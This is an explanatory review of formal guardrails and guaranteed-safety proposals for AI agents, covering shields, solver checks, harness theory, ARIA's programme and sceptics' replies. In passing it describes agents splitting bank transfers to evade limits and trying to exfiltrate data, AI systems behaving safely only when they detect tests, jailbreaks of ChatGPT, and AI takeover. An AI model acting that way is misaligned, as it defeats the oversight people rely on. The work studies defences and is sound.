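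A simulated car learning to drive around a block never crashed when it had a shield, and it learned faster than a car without one, which was still crashing at the end of training. In the video game Seaquest, a shield enforced two rules about when a submarine must surface without changing the learner's performance. The shields in these tests had reliable information about the environment. The grid-world shields used precise abstractions, and the Seaquest shield read its inputs from the simulator's internal state. The results are good evidence that a shield need not slow learning when its model of the environment is accurate, but they don't show how often engineers will get that model right.

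Alshiekh and colleagues argue that a learner is still useful to an engineer who can model the environment, because the model has to cover only what bears on safety and the learner can work out the rest. They concede that needing a model is the main drawback of their approach, but consider it unavoidable wherever the safety of an action depends on the state of the environment.

### Guardrails for language models as a control problem

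The state of a language-model agent is harder to define than the level of water in a tank. It may include a web page, a long conversation and the user's intentions. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) build a safety filter on the model's latent state, its internal encoding of recent observations and actions. Most guardrails for such agents classify outputs as safe or unsafe and refuse the unsafe ones. Refusal can itself be dangerous, for example if the agent is steering a car towards an obstacle at high speed.

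Pandya and colleagues define failure by its consequences, using a margin that measures the distance to the nearest obstacle or the money left in a budget. A learned version of the value function from reachability analysis estimates the smallest margin that will follow each proposed action. If the estimate is not positive, a learned fallback policy chooses a different action. Pandya and colleagues train the value function and the fallback policy together in a simulator, using a one-billion-parameter language model, and the resulting guardrail can supervise other models without retraining.

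In the driving test, the model read a text description of the positions of a car and two round obstacles, and chose how to steer. When the guardrail's own policy steered throughout, the car reached its goal safely in 77.3 per cent of runs and failed in 18.8 per cent. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning and no training for the task, succeeded in 39.5 per cent and failed in 59.4 per cent. A controller with access to the exact state still failed in 13.2 per cent, so working from text explains only part of the guardrail's failures.

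In the shopping test, the agent had to get a cart below 50 dollars by removing at most five items. The guardrail succeeded with seven of eight carts, the same as GPT-4o, while the model it was built from succeeded with five. Eight carts are too few to rank the systems. In a third test, the guardrail could only advise a simulated driver, and its advice reduced the failure rate from 54.7 to 25.4 per cent. When the driver listened only to advice that sounded urgent, the rate fell from 67.8 to 57.1 per cent. Pandya and colleagues gave the guardrail the correct manoeuvre, so this test measured how well it persuaded the driver.

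The method assumes a simulator that reports outcomes reliably, a fixed specification, and a latent state that contains enough information about the world. The last assumption matters because the same text may fit several real situations. A worst-case proof would have to rule out failure in all of them, but the paper's main equations use a single estimate.

Pandya and colleagues state that they give no formal guarantee. A safety proof for a fallback controller would require the monitor to catch every action from which the fallback could not recover, but in their driving test the learned monitor caught 56 per cent of such actions. Pandya and colleagues suggest that conformal prediction, which uses errors on test runs to bound future errors, could provide a statistical guarantee afterwards.

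Their results still support treating safety as a problem of control over time. They paired a fallback policy with a monitor that predicted only whether the next action would cause a failure. On its own, the fallback drove almost as well as the exact-state controller, but the pair did little better than the unprotected agent because the monitor intervened too late for the fallback to recover.

### A proof before each critical action

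Some actions, such as a bank transfer, have effects that an engineer can write down exactly. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formal check before such an action runs. The agent has to express the action in a strict format, and a fixed translator turns it into a logical formula. A program called a solver then tests whether this formula, the current state and the safety rules can all be true together. If they can't, the action does not run. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* the agent has to supply a proof, but here the solver works directly from the action, so the agent has no proof to forge.

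In one example, an agent may transfer at most 500 a day and may change this limit only with a privilege level of at least 10, but its level is 1. It could try to move 600 in three transfers of 200, each within the limit by itself. The solver's state includes the total so far, so the third transfer fails the check because the total would have to be both 600 and at most 500. The agent cannot raise the limit either, because its privilege level is too low.

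Wu and colleagues tested such attacks, along with legitimate transfers, using several leading language models as agents. Their check classified every sequence correctly for the five models that produced valid runs. A conventional access-control system, which judged each action separately, was right only half the time for four of the five. A language model acting as judge was right in 43.3 to 100 per cent of cases. The solver took 0.44 milliseconds on average, excluding the rest of the check, and the judge took about 15 seconds.

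In a longer test, an agent tried to take confidential data from an internal network to the public internet. It read the data in the sixth of twelve rounds, but this marked the session, and a rule barred marked sessions from the public internet. The agent tried other routes, but they all failed, and it gave up.

The theorem is that every reachable state satisfies the rules, however clever or hostile the agent is. It assumes that the formula describes everything the action will do, that the agent cannot alter the rules or the recorded state, and that no action bypasses the check. The model is also deterministic, which matters because the solver establishes only that the action and the rules can be true together. This is enough if the action has only one possible result. If a tool could return several results, the check would have to show that none of them breaks a rule.

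Even when all this holds, the proof covers only the rules written down. The transfer example includes the total, the limit and the privilege level, but not the recipient, so a payment of 400 to a fraudster passes. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that proving no listed rule is violated does not prove that the agent's behaviour is safe. They recommend the method for a limited number of non-negotiable restrictions and consider it less suitable for broad commercial ones.

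### What the supervising software must be able to distinguish

A check on each action also depends on what the supervising software can tell apart when it decides. In *AI Harness*, Zhong and Zhu divide each step of an agent's work into proposal, observation, intervention, disturbance, transition and verification. For example, an agent that pays invoices proposes a payment, and the software records the proposal together with other readings, such as which bank server is in use. The software then intervenes by accepting, changing, delaying or blocking the payment. The disturbance, perhaps a server fault, comes next, followed by the transition, in which the money moves or stays. Finally, the software verifies the result by checking the account.

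The safety condition follows this order. Let C be a set of acceptable states. The software can keep the system in C for one more step from a state x if

for every proposal a, there is an intervention u such that, for every disturbance d, the next state F(x, a, u, d) is in C.

To find the states that can be kept safe indefinitely, an algorithm starts with all acceptable states and removes those that fail the condition. Some of the remaining states may have relied on the ones just removed, so it repeats the test until there are no more states to remove.

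Designers like to keep the state small, and an agent's history is an obvious thing to leave out. Suppose this is the last chance to pay an invoice, and the supplier must receive the money exactly once. The bank rejected an earlier payment in one possible history and accepted it in another. The agent has lost track of which happened and proposes "pay the invoice" in both. The software can either send the payment or block it.

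| History | Send | Block |
|---|---|---|
| Bank rejected the earlier payment | Safe: paid once | Unsafe: never paid |
| Bank accepted the earlier payment | Unsafe: paid twice | Safe: paid once |

The software has a safe intervention in each history if it keeps the bank's earlier answer. But if the designer merges the two histories into one state, "invoice due today", the software must use the same intervention in both, and no intervention is safe in both, even though the merged model includes every proposal.

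Zhong and Zhu prove that merging histories in this way can shrink the certifiable region but never enlarge it. The region stays the same exactly when, for each state and proposal in it, at least one intervention is safe for every history that could have produced that proposal in that state. Checking the histories in pairs is not enough. For example, if three histories have the safe interventions {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}, any two of them share an intervention, but no intervention is safe for all three.

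The loss can occur even if history has no effect on what an action does. An agent might write dates day-first or month-first, depending on how its session began. Day-first dates corrupt a New York database, and month-first dates corrupt a London one. A day-first session in London and a month-first session in New York can both run safely forever. But a model that records only the city has to allow for both formats in each, so neither city can be certified as safe. Zhong and Zhu's construction, in which the certifiable region shrinks to nothing, has the same structure.

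The agent's proposal can sometimes supply the missing information. If the agent proposed "pay the invoice" only after a rejection and "close the file" only after a successful payment, the software could infer the history from the proposal. Zhong and Zhu prove that seeing the proposal before intervening never makes safety harder to achieve and can make it possible when it otherwise would not be. The inference is reliable only if the assumption about when the agent makes each proposal is correct.

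If the software has no direct record of the history, it must keep track of every state that is still possible and choose an intervention that is safe for all of them. With N possible combinations of state and history, it may have to consider up to 2ᴺ − 1 sets, which is more than a million for N = 20. Many agents shorten their history by having a language model summarise it. Zhong and Zhu accept such a summary only if it preserves every distinction that matters to future proposals, observations and safe actions.

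They tested the theory with models from the DeepSeek, Qwen and GPT-4 families on tasks that required two, four or six updates to a record. Two servers, A and B, took turns at being in charge, and an update sent to the wrong one counted as a violation. The software could send each update to A or B, or hold it. A first attempt might fail to save the update yet return the same acknowledgement as a success, and saving an update twice was also a violation. Zhong and Zhu then removed one resource at a time. In 428 of the 450 episodes for each version, the agent's proposals stayed within the modelled set, with these results:

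| What the software lacked | Violations | Tasks completed | Completions it could confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 428 | 428 |
| Information about which server was in charge | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The ability to use server B | 0 | 410 | 410 |
| A check of whether the update was saved | 0 | 410 | None |

Without information about the servers, only holding was safe in both cases, so the software held and never finished the task. When Zhong and Zhu forced it to choose a server, half its choices were violations. Each version followed the cautious policy that the theory prescribes, so the experiment confirms the reasoning for this set-up but cannot show how often agents in ordinary use run into such problems.

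All four versions had a perfect safety record, including the one that completed nothing. Zhong and Zhu therefore require a separate certificate for progress, which gives the maximum number of steps the task can take. Only the full version had this certificate, which guaranteed at most two attempts per update, and all 428 episodes stayed within that bound.

In the other 22 episodes, the agent proposed something outside the modelled set, such as repeating a finished update or stopping too early. The theorem does not cover such proposals, and each of these episodes ended when one occurred. With these episodes included, the full version completed 95.1 per cent of its tasks.

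## The case for Guaranteed Safe AI

Zhong and Zhu could certify their supervising software because they could list everything two servers might do. Dalrymple and colleagues want similar assurance for AI systems that run power grids, drive cars or advise patients, where nobody can make a complete list. They published their framework, Guaranteed Safe AI, in May 2024. The 17 co-authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark. They argue that developers of the most dangerous AI systems should have to demonstrate safety at least as rigorously as makers of aircraft and nuclear power plants do.

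### The definition

Under Definition 3.1 of the framework, a Guaranteed Safe AI system has a quantitative safety guarantee, produced by a world model, a specification and a verifier together. The specification must express how much risk society will accept, ideally after public deliberation. For a power grid, it might allow a blackout in one district once a year but a city-wide blackout only once a century. The verifier must provide a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model. The world model must include every future effect of the system and its environment that matters to the specification and, where feasible, should be a sound overapproximation. The world model requirement is the hardest to meet, because no proof can confirm that a model includes everything important.

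An appendix puts the definition into symbols. For each policy π and world model m, the specification ψ gives a number ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1, such as the probability of a blackout. The verifier computes a set of possible values for this number, and the policy passes if the set lies within permitted limits. If the limit is 0.5 per cent, a verifier that narrows the probability to between 0 and 0.4 per cent accepts the policy. A verifier that can only narrow it to between 0 and 0.8 per cent rejects the policy, even if the true value is 0.3 per cent.

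A specification must also be possible to satisfy completely, and some reward functions are not. A system that earns more reward for each gain in a power grid's reliability always has a reason to go further, perhaps by extreme means, but one that only has to keep the risk of blackouts below a limit can stop once it has done so.

### A grid schedule at the gatekeeper

Dalrymple built a research programme on these ideas at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder. Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) proposes a gatekeeper that lets an AI system act only if a proof certificate shows that the action meets the specification. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) gives balancing electricity grids as an example.

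Suppose an AI system has to schedule a small grid's supply from 6 to 7 p.m. Engineers have written a world model with help from other AI systems and audited it themselves. In the model, demand is between 900 and 1,000 megawatts and wind power is between 150 and 250. The specification requires enough supply to cover demand in every case the model allows.

The system proposes 600 megawatts of gas power and 150 of hydropower, with a battery that can add up to 50. The gatekeeper finds that if demand reaches 1,000 megawatts and the wind farms deliver only 150, the grid will be 50 megawatts short. It rejects the schedule and returns this counterexample to the system, which raises the gas power to 650. The lowest available supply is now 650 + 150 + 50 + 150 = 1,000 megawatts, equal to the highest possible demand. The certificate consists of this sum and the bounds it uses. The schedule goes to the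 power stations only after a checking program confirms that the bounds come from the audited model and that the sum is correct.

A certificate for a real grid might have to cover thousands of lines and generators, and it could be very hard to find. Checking it should still be easy. Dalrymple would therefore leave the search to powerful AI systems, which nobody has to trust because an invalid proof fails the check no matter who or what produced it. If verification fails, a fallback controller takes over, as in the simplex design.

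The proof covers only the schedule and its modelled effects, not the weights of the neural network that wrote it, so the same schedule would pass if a person had written it. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore don't need to assume anything about how developers trained the system or whether anyone can interpret it. For the same reason, the proof does not show that the network is honest or that its next schedule will be safe, so each schedule needs its own certificate.

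Dalrymple also planned to certify some neural controllers in advance. Such a proof has to cover every command the controller might give, so it depends on the controller's network, but not on the larger models that helped write the world model and find the proof.

### Uncertainty without probabilities

The grid model above gives ranges for demand and wind without saying how likely each value is. For other quantities, such as how often a gas turbine fails, engineers may have enough records to estimate a probability. The July 2024 revision of the framework adds to its summary that a world model should handle both kinds of uncertainty. It uses the term Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight, for uncertainty to which nobody can assign probabilities. In the formal definition, the model returns a set of probability distributions for each state s and action a:

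m(s, a) ⊆ Δ(O × S),

where S is the set of states, O is the set of observations, and Δ(O × S) contains every probability distribution over pairs of the two. If the model returns only one distribution, it is an ordinary probabilistic model. If it returns several, a guarantee has to hold for all of them.

Suppose the grid also imports electricity from a neighbouring country, and the specification limits the probability of a shortage to 0.5 per cent. The probability is 0.1 per cent if the imports continue and 2 per cent if they stop, but nobody knows how likely that country is to stop them. An engineer who guessed 10 per cent would calculate 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 2, or 0.29 per cent, and accept the schedule. A verifier that treats the imports as a Knightian uncertainty uses the worse figure, 2 per cent, and rejects it. That result does not depend on a guess, but the grid's operator has to pay for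 extra reserves that it may not need.

### Which world models and verifiers are good enough

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None: the assumptions are implicit in the training data and the code |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people can test against models from the scientific literature |
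| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics |
| 5 | None: the specification has to hold in every possible world |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" proposes methods that would all produce world models at level 2 or above, and Dalrymple aimed for levels 2 to 4. Engineers who write a model by hand could reach level 4 or 5, but probably not for people, ecosystems or the world economy. For these, a language model might write the world model as a probabilistic program, which would reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit it. A single system can combine a rigorous model of its sensors with a weaker model of society, but its guarantee is then only as reliable as the weakest model the proof uses. At level 2, the weakest model may be a learned one that experts have tested but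 not fully audited.

The scale for verifiers runs from 0 to 10. Levels 1 to 5 are forms of testing, from improvised trials to automated searches that use the system's internal states to find failures. A verifier at level 6 or 7 would cover every input if it ran forever, and at level 7 it first searches where failures seem most likely. A level 8 verifier can also report how much it has left uncovered after a finite time. At level 9, the verifier gives an upper limit on the probability of failure, and this limit is certain to hold in the model. At level 10, people can also read and check the proof of the limit.

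Dalrymple and colleagues require level 8, 9 or 10 for a strong guarantee. Dalrymple also counts level 7 as Guaranteed Safe AI, and Definition 3.1 appears to allow this because it includes guarantees that hold only in the limit of infinite computation. The difference matters to a grid operator who needs an answer by 6 p.m., because after an hour a level 7 verifier might estimate the risk at 0.1 per cent without any bound on the error.

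### Why testing is not enough

Testing can prove that a system behaves unsafely, but a clean result covers only the inputs tested. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users bypassed its safety precautions within a day of its release. Users also build models into larger programs that call them repeatedly. Dalrymple argues that the number of ways to do this grows even faster than the number of possible prompts, so no list of test questions can represent them all.

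Tests can still yield useful numbers. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a self-driving car that covers a million miles without help from its test driver, which suggests a failure rate below one per million miles. This is fairly weak evidence, since a car that failed once per million miles on average would still have a 37 per cent chance of covering that distance without a failure. Ruling out that rate with 95 per cent confidence would take about three million miles without a failure. The estimate also depends on later roads resembling the test roads, and they could differ if people drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they are used to them.

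An AI system violates this assumption if it recognises tests and behaves safely whenever it detects one. A million clean tests of such a system are no more informative than one. The gatekeeper avoids this problem because it checks the schedule that the grid will use, so an unsafe schedule fails the check however safely the system behaved in tests.

The argument shows that tests can support a guarantee only if deployment resembles them in the ways that matter, but it doesn't show that a proof will be available instead. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper theory of engineering later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. The comparison shows how much theory can add to trial and error. But bridge engineers had a physics of loads and materials, and nobody has a comparable theory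 of how an AI system's advice will affect a society.

They also accept that a guarantee may not require a separate world model. An alternative might be to extract readable rules from a neural network and prove statements about those rules. They suspect that a world model will often be simpler than the extracted rules, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a winning strategy, but consider this an empirical question. In the meantime, they recommend easier methods such as testing alongside the more ambitious ones.

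### Making assumptions explicit

A valid proof about a wrong model can give false confidence, as with the car on the wet road. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every method of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that may be wrong. A tester, for example, assumes that future users will behave like the ones in the test. A world model puts such assumptions in writing, so regulators and the public can challenge them. In the grid example, someone who remembers demand reaching 1,050 megawatts can object to the upper bound of 1,000 before it causes a blackout. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if nobody can model the world well enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, presumably nobody can ensure it by any other method.

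This is a good answer to critics who reject world models merely because they contain assumptions, but it doesn't settle whether a proof needs stronger assumptions than competing methods do. A trial on a real grid includes the effects of faulty meters and tired operators even if nobody anticipated them, whereas a proof accounts for only what is in the model.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that the most worrying scenarios presuppose a fairly predictable world. An AI system could take control from humans only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, and a world predictable enough for that should also be one we can model accurately enough. This is some reason for optimism about the models, but a planner needs only one route that works and can adjust it along the way, while a safety proof has to cover every route to harm. People might also be unable to audit an AI system's model,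 even if it were accurate enough.

Certificates could also help companies or states that do not trust each other reach agreements, because each side could check the certificates independently, much as verification has helped states agree on nuclear treaties. The cost of certification might fall over time, because developers could reuse specifications and verification methods, whereas they have to repeat a full set of tests for each new system.

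### Proof as the only path

Two of the co-authors, Tegmark and Omohundro, had already proposed a more radical programme in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), in which formal proofs would govern computer chips, laboratories, weapons and even social institutions. They call anything that provably meets a formal specification a provably compliant system. Its software would come with a proof that running it meets the specification, an idea from the computer scientist George Necula known as proof-carrying code. Provably compliant hardware would refuse to run code without such a proof. Secure devices called provable contracts would check formal rules before a drone could take off or a machine could synthesise DNA, and further contracts would control changes to the rules.

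One of their examples is a chip that needs a steady supply of digital tokens to keep working. If the tokens expired quickly, a regulator could shut down every AI system that depended on them by not issuing new ones. No one would have to find the systems or persuade their owners to cooperate.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the most powerful deployed systems will generally not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. Neural networks would discover useful algorithms, and AI would then rewrite these as ordinary code with proofs. They argue that this need not reduce performance, because the advantage of neural networks is in how they learn rather than how they run. A model might write out its own knowledge as code, but this might require human-level intelligence, and some researchers think waiting until then would be too late. A second AI system could instead analyse the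 network's internal workings and translate them into code.

In "Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI", Tegmark and Omohundro begin their argument with Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that any statement true in every structure satisfying a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Since every computer has a finite number of states, they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. A sufficiently powerful AI system may find that way, and a malicious one will use it.

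The conclusion is correct for a computer with a complete formal description. In principle, somebody could list every state the computer can reach, and the list would either contain a violation or prove that there is none. But even 300 bits of memory have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states. A proof of safety may exist but be too long for anyone to find, so failure to find one does not show that a system is unsafe. An attacker may also never find a flaw that exists. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that infrastructure could in theory be safe without an explicit proof, but they reply that people would then have to rely on evidence, which a hostile AI system could manipulate.

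Tegmark and Omohundro emphasise that even a superintelligent system cannot do what is provably impossible, but the theorem also applies only to the machine as the axioms describe it. They mention an attack in which a chip contains a hidden capacitor, which a rare instruction gradually charges until it opens a back door. A proof about the chip's intended logic would not cover this attack, because that logic does not include the capacitor. They therefore want formal models of physical hardware, as well as sensors that detect tampering and trigger the deletion of secret keys.

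Proponents of Guaranteed Safe AI propose to start with the easier specifications, such as the requirement that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. They do not claim that anyone can yet write a specification for "don't drive humanity extinct".

### ARIA's change of course

ARIA's programme originally aimed to demonstrate a gatekeeper in at least one narrow domain, to help convince the world that advanced AI should operate only under such safeguards. In a simplified game-theoretic model, Dalrymple finds that rival developers could rationally agree to this if the research takes less than about 15 years and the safeguarded systems deliver more than about 5 per cent of the economic value of unconstrained AI along the way. For the first applications, he looked for problems that scientists already understand in principle and whose outcomes remain predictable despite tiny differences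 in starting conditions.

Nora Ammann, who co-authored the framework and was then the programme's technical specialist, defended a similarly narrow scope in 2025. She considered the approach suitable for power grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots, because safe conversation seemed impossible to specify formally. She also excluded problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She meant the approach for AI systems that are too dangerous for current safeguards but not capable enough to discover new physics. It would contain these systems without trying to change their goals. She expected that many narrow applications could together provide broad protection.

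This scope is easier to defend, but it leaves a gap in the argument from necessity. If tests cannot guarantee that a chatbot is safe, and nobody can write the specification that a proof would need, then the chatbot has no safety guarantee.

The programme originally had three strands, for tools, machine learning and applications. In November 2025 ARIA dropped the machine-learning strand, which would have adapted AI models to write world models and find proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon acquire many of these abilities anyway. He also thought ARIA would most likely have found no team worth funding.

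ARIA then cancelled its planned second call for applications in physical systems such as grids, although existing projects could finish. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives a further reason. The plan had relied on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which proved false. A gatekeeper cannot restrain an openly available model because anyone can run the model without the gatekeeper.

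Ammann later replaced Dalrymple as director and published a new thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. In it, Ammann judges that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely, and shifts the aim to making society more resilient. The £18 million once intended for machine learning now goes to tools that let teams of AI agents write formal models and proofs very quickly. People would focus on auditing the specifications and assumptions. The tools should not require blind trust in the agents, but Ammann acknowledges that the tools' usefulness still depends on how aligned and reliable the agents are.

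The first applications are in cybersecurity, where ARIA is spending £22 million of the programme's £59 million on eight projects. Their targets range from the containment of AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, is a precedent. Its formally verified software components, such as the operating-system core seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

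HACMS is strong evidence that proofs can protect software in practice. It is much weaker evidence about world models of economies or human bodies, which are far harder to describe formally than a program. Ammann still plans to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature. Until then, ARIA has postponed the best test of the wider framework, which is to show an AI system running a valuable physical process better than existing methods do, under a quantitative guarantee.

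## The practical sceptics' case: proofs cover models, not the world

Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds, two of the practical sceptics, doubt that proofs will give strong guarantees against the AI threats that matter most. Those threats involve the physical and social world, and a proof covers only a formal description of it. The practical sceptics do not oppose formal verification. Dickson, who set out a detailed version of their case in 2024, expects verification to help make self-driving cars safer and to keep bugs out of the software that runs power plants. Hatfield-Dodds, a software engineer, supports research on Guaranteed Safe AI but turned down an offer to co-author the framework.

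### The argument from precedent

Tegmark and Omohundro propose drones and DNA synthesisers with proofs that they cannot do certain kinds of harm. Dickson points out that such proofs would be worth a lot of money even if nobody were worried about AI, so if they were remotely practical, several examples should come to mind, and he knows of none. Nobody sells a drone with a proof that it cannot crash. Self-driving cars have no such proof either, although lives depend on them and their developers have spent heavily on safety. The developers do use formal verification, but on the car's onboard models, which only roughly approximate the road.

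Dickson's main example is the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used the verification tool PropCheck to guarantee that the lander's software would not fail because of bugs in its own code. The guarantee did not cover the physical process of landing, or even software failures caused by a short circuit or a defective transistor.

By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20 per cent of the failure risk to software. Perfect software verification would remove that fifth, cutting the failure rate from 50 to about 40 per cent. These are historical averages, not the odds for Perseverance, but they show that most of a mission's risk can remain even when its software is proved correct.

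Dickson expects five limitations to hold in the near term:

1. Proofs will not give strong guarantees about how AI systems behave in the physical world, only about rough approximations of that behaviour over short periods.
2. There will be no strong guarantees against threats that are hard to model formally, which include most or all of those of greatest concern.
3. For most AI threats, nobody will have good enough data about the starting conditions.
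4. Major help from AI will come only with superintelligence, if it comes at all, and by then it will be too late.
5. Anyone who relies on a proof about a deployed machine will also have to inspect that machine intensively and continuously.

Engineers have conditional proofs about physical motion, including some from work on the aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS X, but no proof that an aircraft will never crash. Guaranteed Safe AI also requires a conditional proof, so these proofs can count as precedents. But they cover a few quantities that obey well-understood physics, so they do little to show that anyone could prove similar claims about an economy or an epidemic.

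The lack of examples may also reflect cost, because until recently experts had to write most proofs largely by hand, and few customers would have paid for that. Dickson accepts that AI will probably make proofs easier to find, but he considers modelling harder than proving, and making proofs easier to find does not improve the models.

### From property to reality

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, explains the difficulty with four levels of abstraction. They can be applied to the car that must stop before an obstacle:

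| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Property | What should always or never be true | The car never hits the obstacle |
| Specification | A description of what the system does | Full braking starts when the gap is 35 metres |
| Implementation | The thing that does it | The program in the car's computer |
| Reality | What people care about in the end | The car on the road |

The safety specification in Guaranteed Safe AI is closer to what he calls a property.

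Something can go wrong between any two neighbouring levels. One proof can show that the 35-metre rule keeps the car from hitting the obstacle if the brakes deliver 6 m/s², and another can show that the program follows the rule. Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a testing library with about a million users. It skips the specification and searches for inputs that make a program violate a property. Neither the proofs nor such a search would reveal that the road is wet. A supporter of formal methods agrees in *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* (2025) that proofs of software correctness connect the implementation to the specification but not the specification to the world.

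Guaranteed Safe AI tries to close the last gap with a world model. Hatfield-Dodds objects that this doesn't solve the problem and that "you've just moved it around a bit", because somebody still has to show that the model matches the world closely enough and that the verifier is sound. He would rather developers spent the time on threat modelling, asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

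Moving the problem from the system to the model can still be worthwhile if the model is easier to check. For the car, a proof replaces the question of whether the software will ever cause a collision with questions such as how hard the brakes can slow the car on this road, which a mechanic can measure. One researcher who works on Guaranteed Safe AI and mostly agrees with the talk argues similarly that if every software module has a proof, any remaining error must lie in the world model or the specification, so people know where to look. The benefit is much smaller when the model has to describe how millions of people will respond to an AI system's advice, because auditing the model could then be as hard as judging the system directly.

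Hatfield-Dodds also considers having AI write verified software tools instead of acting in the world itself. He welcomes the tools but expects people to keep using learned systems for the tasks where machine learning outperforms explicit software. Somebody could also easily turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best action, written as commands for a robot. Omohundro replies that this is why society needs gatekeepers and infrastructure that powerful AI cannot subvert. This addresses the risk of tools becoming agents, but every gatekeeper needs a model of what the robot's actions will do, which was the original difficulty.

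### The charge of shifting scope

Ammann answered many of these objections in 2025, and Hatfield-Dodds responded that advocates change what they are defending. He says they have well-understood, closed domains that exclude ordinary language in mind when they discuss feasibility, but cite the need for rigorous guarantees for current or near-future AI when they argue that the approach is important. They also present it as a complement to current safety practice while calling that practice inadequate. He acknowledges that these claims often come from different people.

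The published claims do vary this much. Tegmark and Omohundro call their approach "the only path which guarantees safe controlled AGI", and Dalrymple and colleagues argue that theirs is necessary and that the main alternatives are inadequate. Ammann limits the approach to areas such as power grids. Her position is consistent, since verified infrastructure would give a hostile AI fewer targets even if nobody could verify a chatbot. But it does not show that every powerful AI system needs a guarantee or could have one. Another critic asked what fraction of economically valuable work would remain if people used the most capable AI only where they could formally verify the result. If the fraction is small, developers will have a strong incentive to run unverified systems for the rest.

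A guarantee is conditional, so it makes sense to monitor at runtime whether its conditions still hold. Hatfield-Dodds considers runtime monitoring an excellent idea, but he goes too far in saying it would be "entirely pointless" for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. He is right, though, that a system that needs monitoring does not have a guarantee about the world in the everyday sense.

He also dismissed the approach as vaporware and asked for a demonstration instead of more papers. One commenter called this unfair, because the framework was less than a year old and projects funded by ARIA and others would test it. But because ARIA has turned to cybersecurity, most of the evidence from its programme will be about software for now.

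### What the replies answer

Dickson contrasts guarantees with estimates, such as an engineer's figure for how likely a bridge is to fail. He thinks most advocates are promising a failure rate of zero. Ammann calls this a false dichotomy, because proofs can give different degrees of assurance, including upper limits on the probability of failure.

She is right about what the framework requires, but the guarantee still depends on the model. Suppose a proof shows that a system fails at most once in a million runs if its model is correct, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the model is wrong in some way that matters. The proof then guarantees only that the overall risk is at most about 1 per cent. A better proof would hardly change that figure, and the 1 per cent has to come from measurement or judgement.

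Ammann has a better answer to Dickson's complaint that guarantees will cover only short periods. An operator can approve a system for a limited time and switch it to a safe mode if no new proof is ready when the time runs out. The simplex design already works this way. Short guarantees are therefore enough wherever a safe mode exists, but switching to one cannot undo the effects of advice that people have already acted on.

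Ammann also says that the approach would not solve all AI risk. This answers the charge of overclaiming against her own position, but not against the stronger claims made by others. One supporter, who sees the approach as a few imperfect layers of protection among many, concedes that "guaranteed" is then the wrong word.

In a more ambitious reply, Omohundro stands by the argument he made with Tegmark and concludes that a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely unsafe, though he does not claim that formal methods make safety easy. In the discussion below *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024), he gives the example of Sinkclose, a security flaw in AMD processors that goes back to 2006 but made the news only in 2024. Such cases are good evidence against trusting a system merely because nobody has broken it yet.

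A proof may not be enough to show that a system is secure. The security researcher Ross Anderson used a formal logic to prove that electronic cheques in a payment system called UEPS were recent and carried an appropriate key. He later found a bug that the proof did not cover: the system encrypted with two keys and did not bind them together properly. A reader with experience in cryptography, replying to Goldhaber and Omohundro, warns that such failures happen often, and that either the proof or its formal definition of security turns out to be wrong, even after decades of work on both.

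Omohundro recognises the problem. He notes that mechanical engineers have good models of how steel beams bend, but that an adversary who tampers with the beams' manufacture can invalidate those models. He would therefore extend the formal models to cover weaknesses in their own assumptions. The sceptics doubt that anyone can do this for the systems that matter. His claim that a proof is necessary is compatible with their claim that a good enough one is out of reach.

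### A bet on a lock

One project that Goldhaber and Omohundro suggest is a mechanical lock that provably cannot be picked. Hatfield-Dodds called it "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach" and offered to bet, at odds of up to ten to one, that nobody would attempt it or that the attempt would fail. Omohundro declined, explaining that he was saying such projects should happen, not that they would. Goldhaber, a co-author of the Guaranteed Safe AI framework, accepted and staked $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000.

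Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if there is no formally verified lock design, if the proof fails to rule out mechanical picking, or if fewer than three consistent copies of the lock exist. The design must allow at least a thousand different secure keys, and lock pickers must be able to study it in advance. If such a lock exists, experts have until the end of 2027 to open it. Goldhaber wins if they make credible attempts and fail, and Hatfield-Dodds wins if anyone succeeds. If nobody makes a credible attempt, each gives half his stake to charity. The team behind LessWrong, the online forum where they made the bet, will settle disputes.

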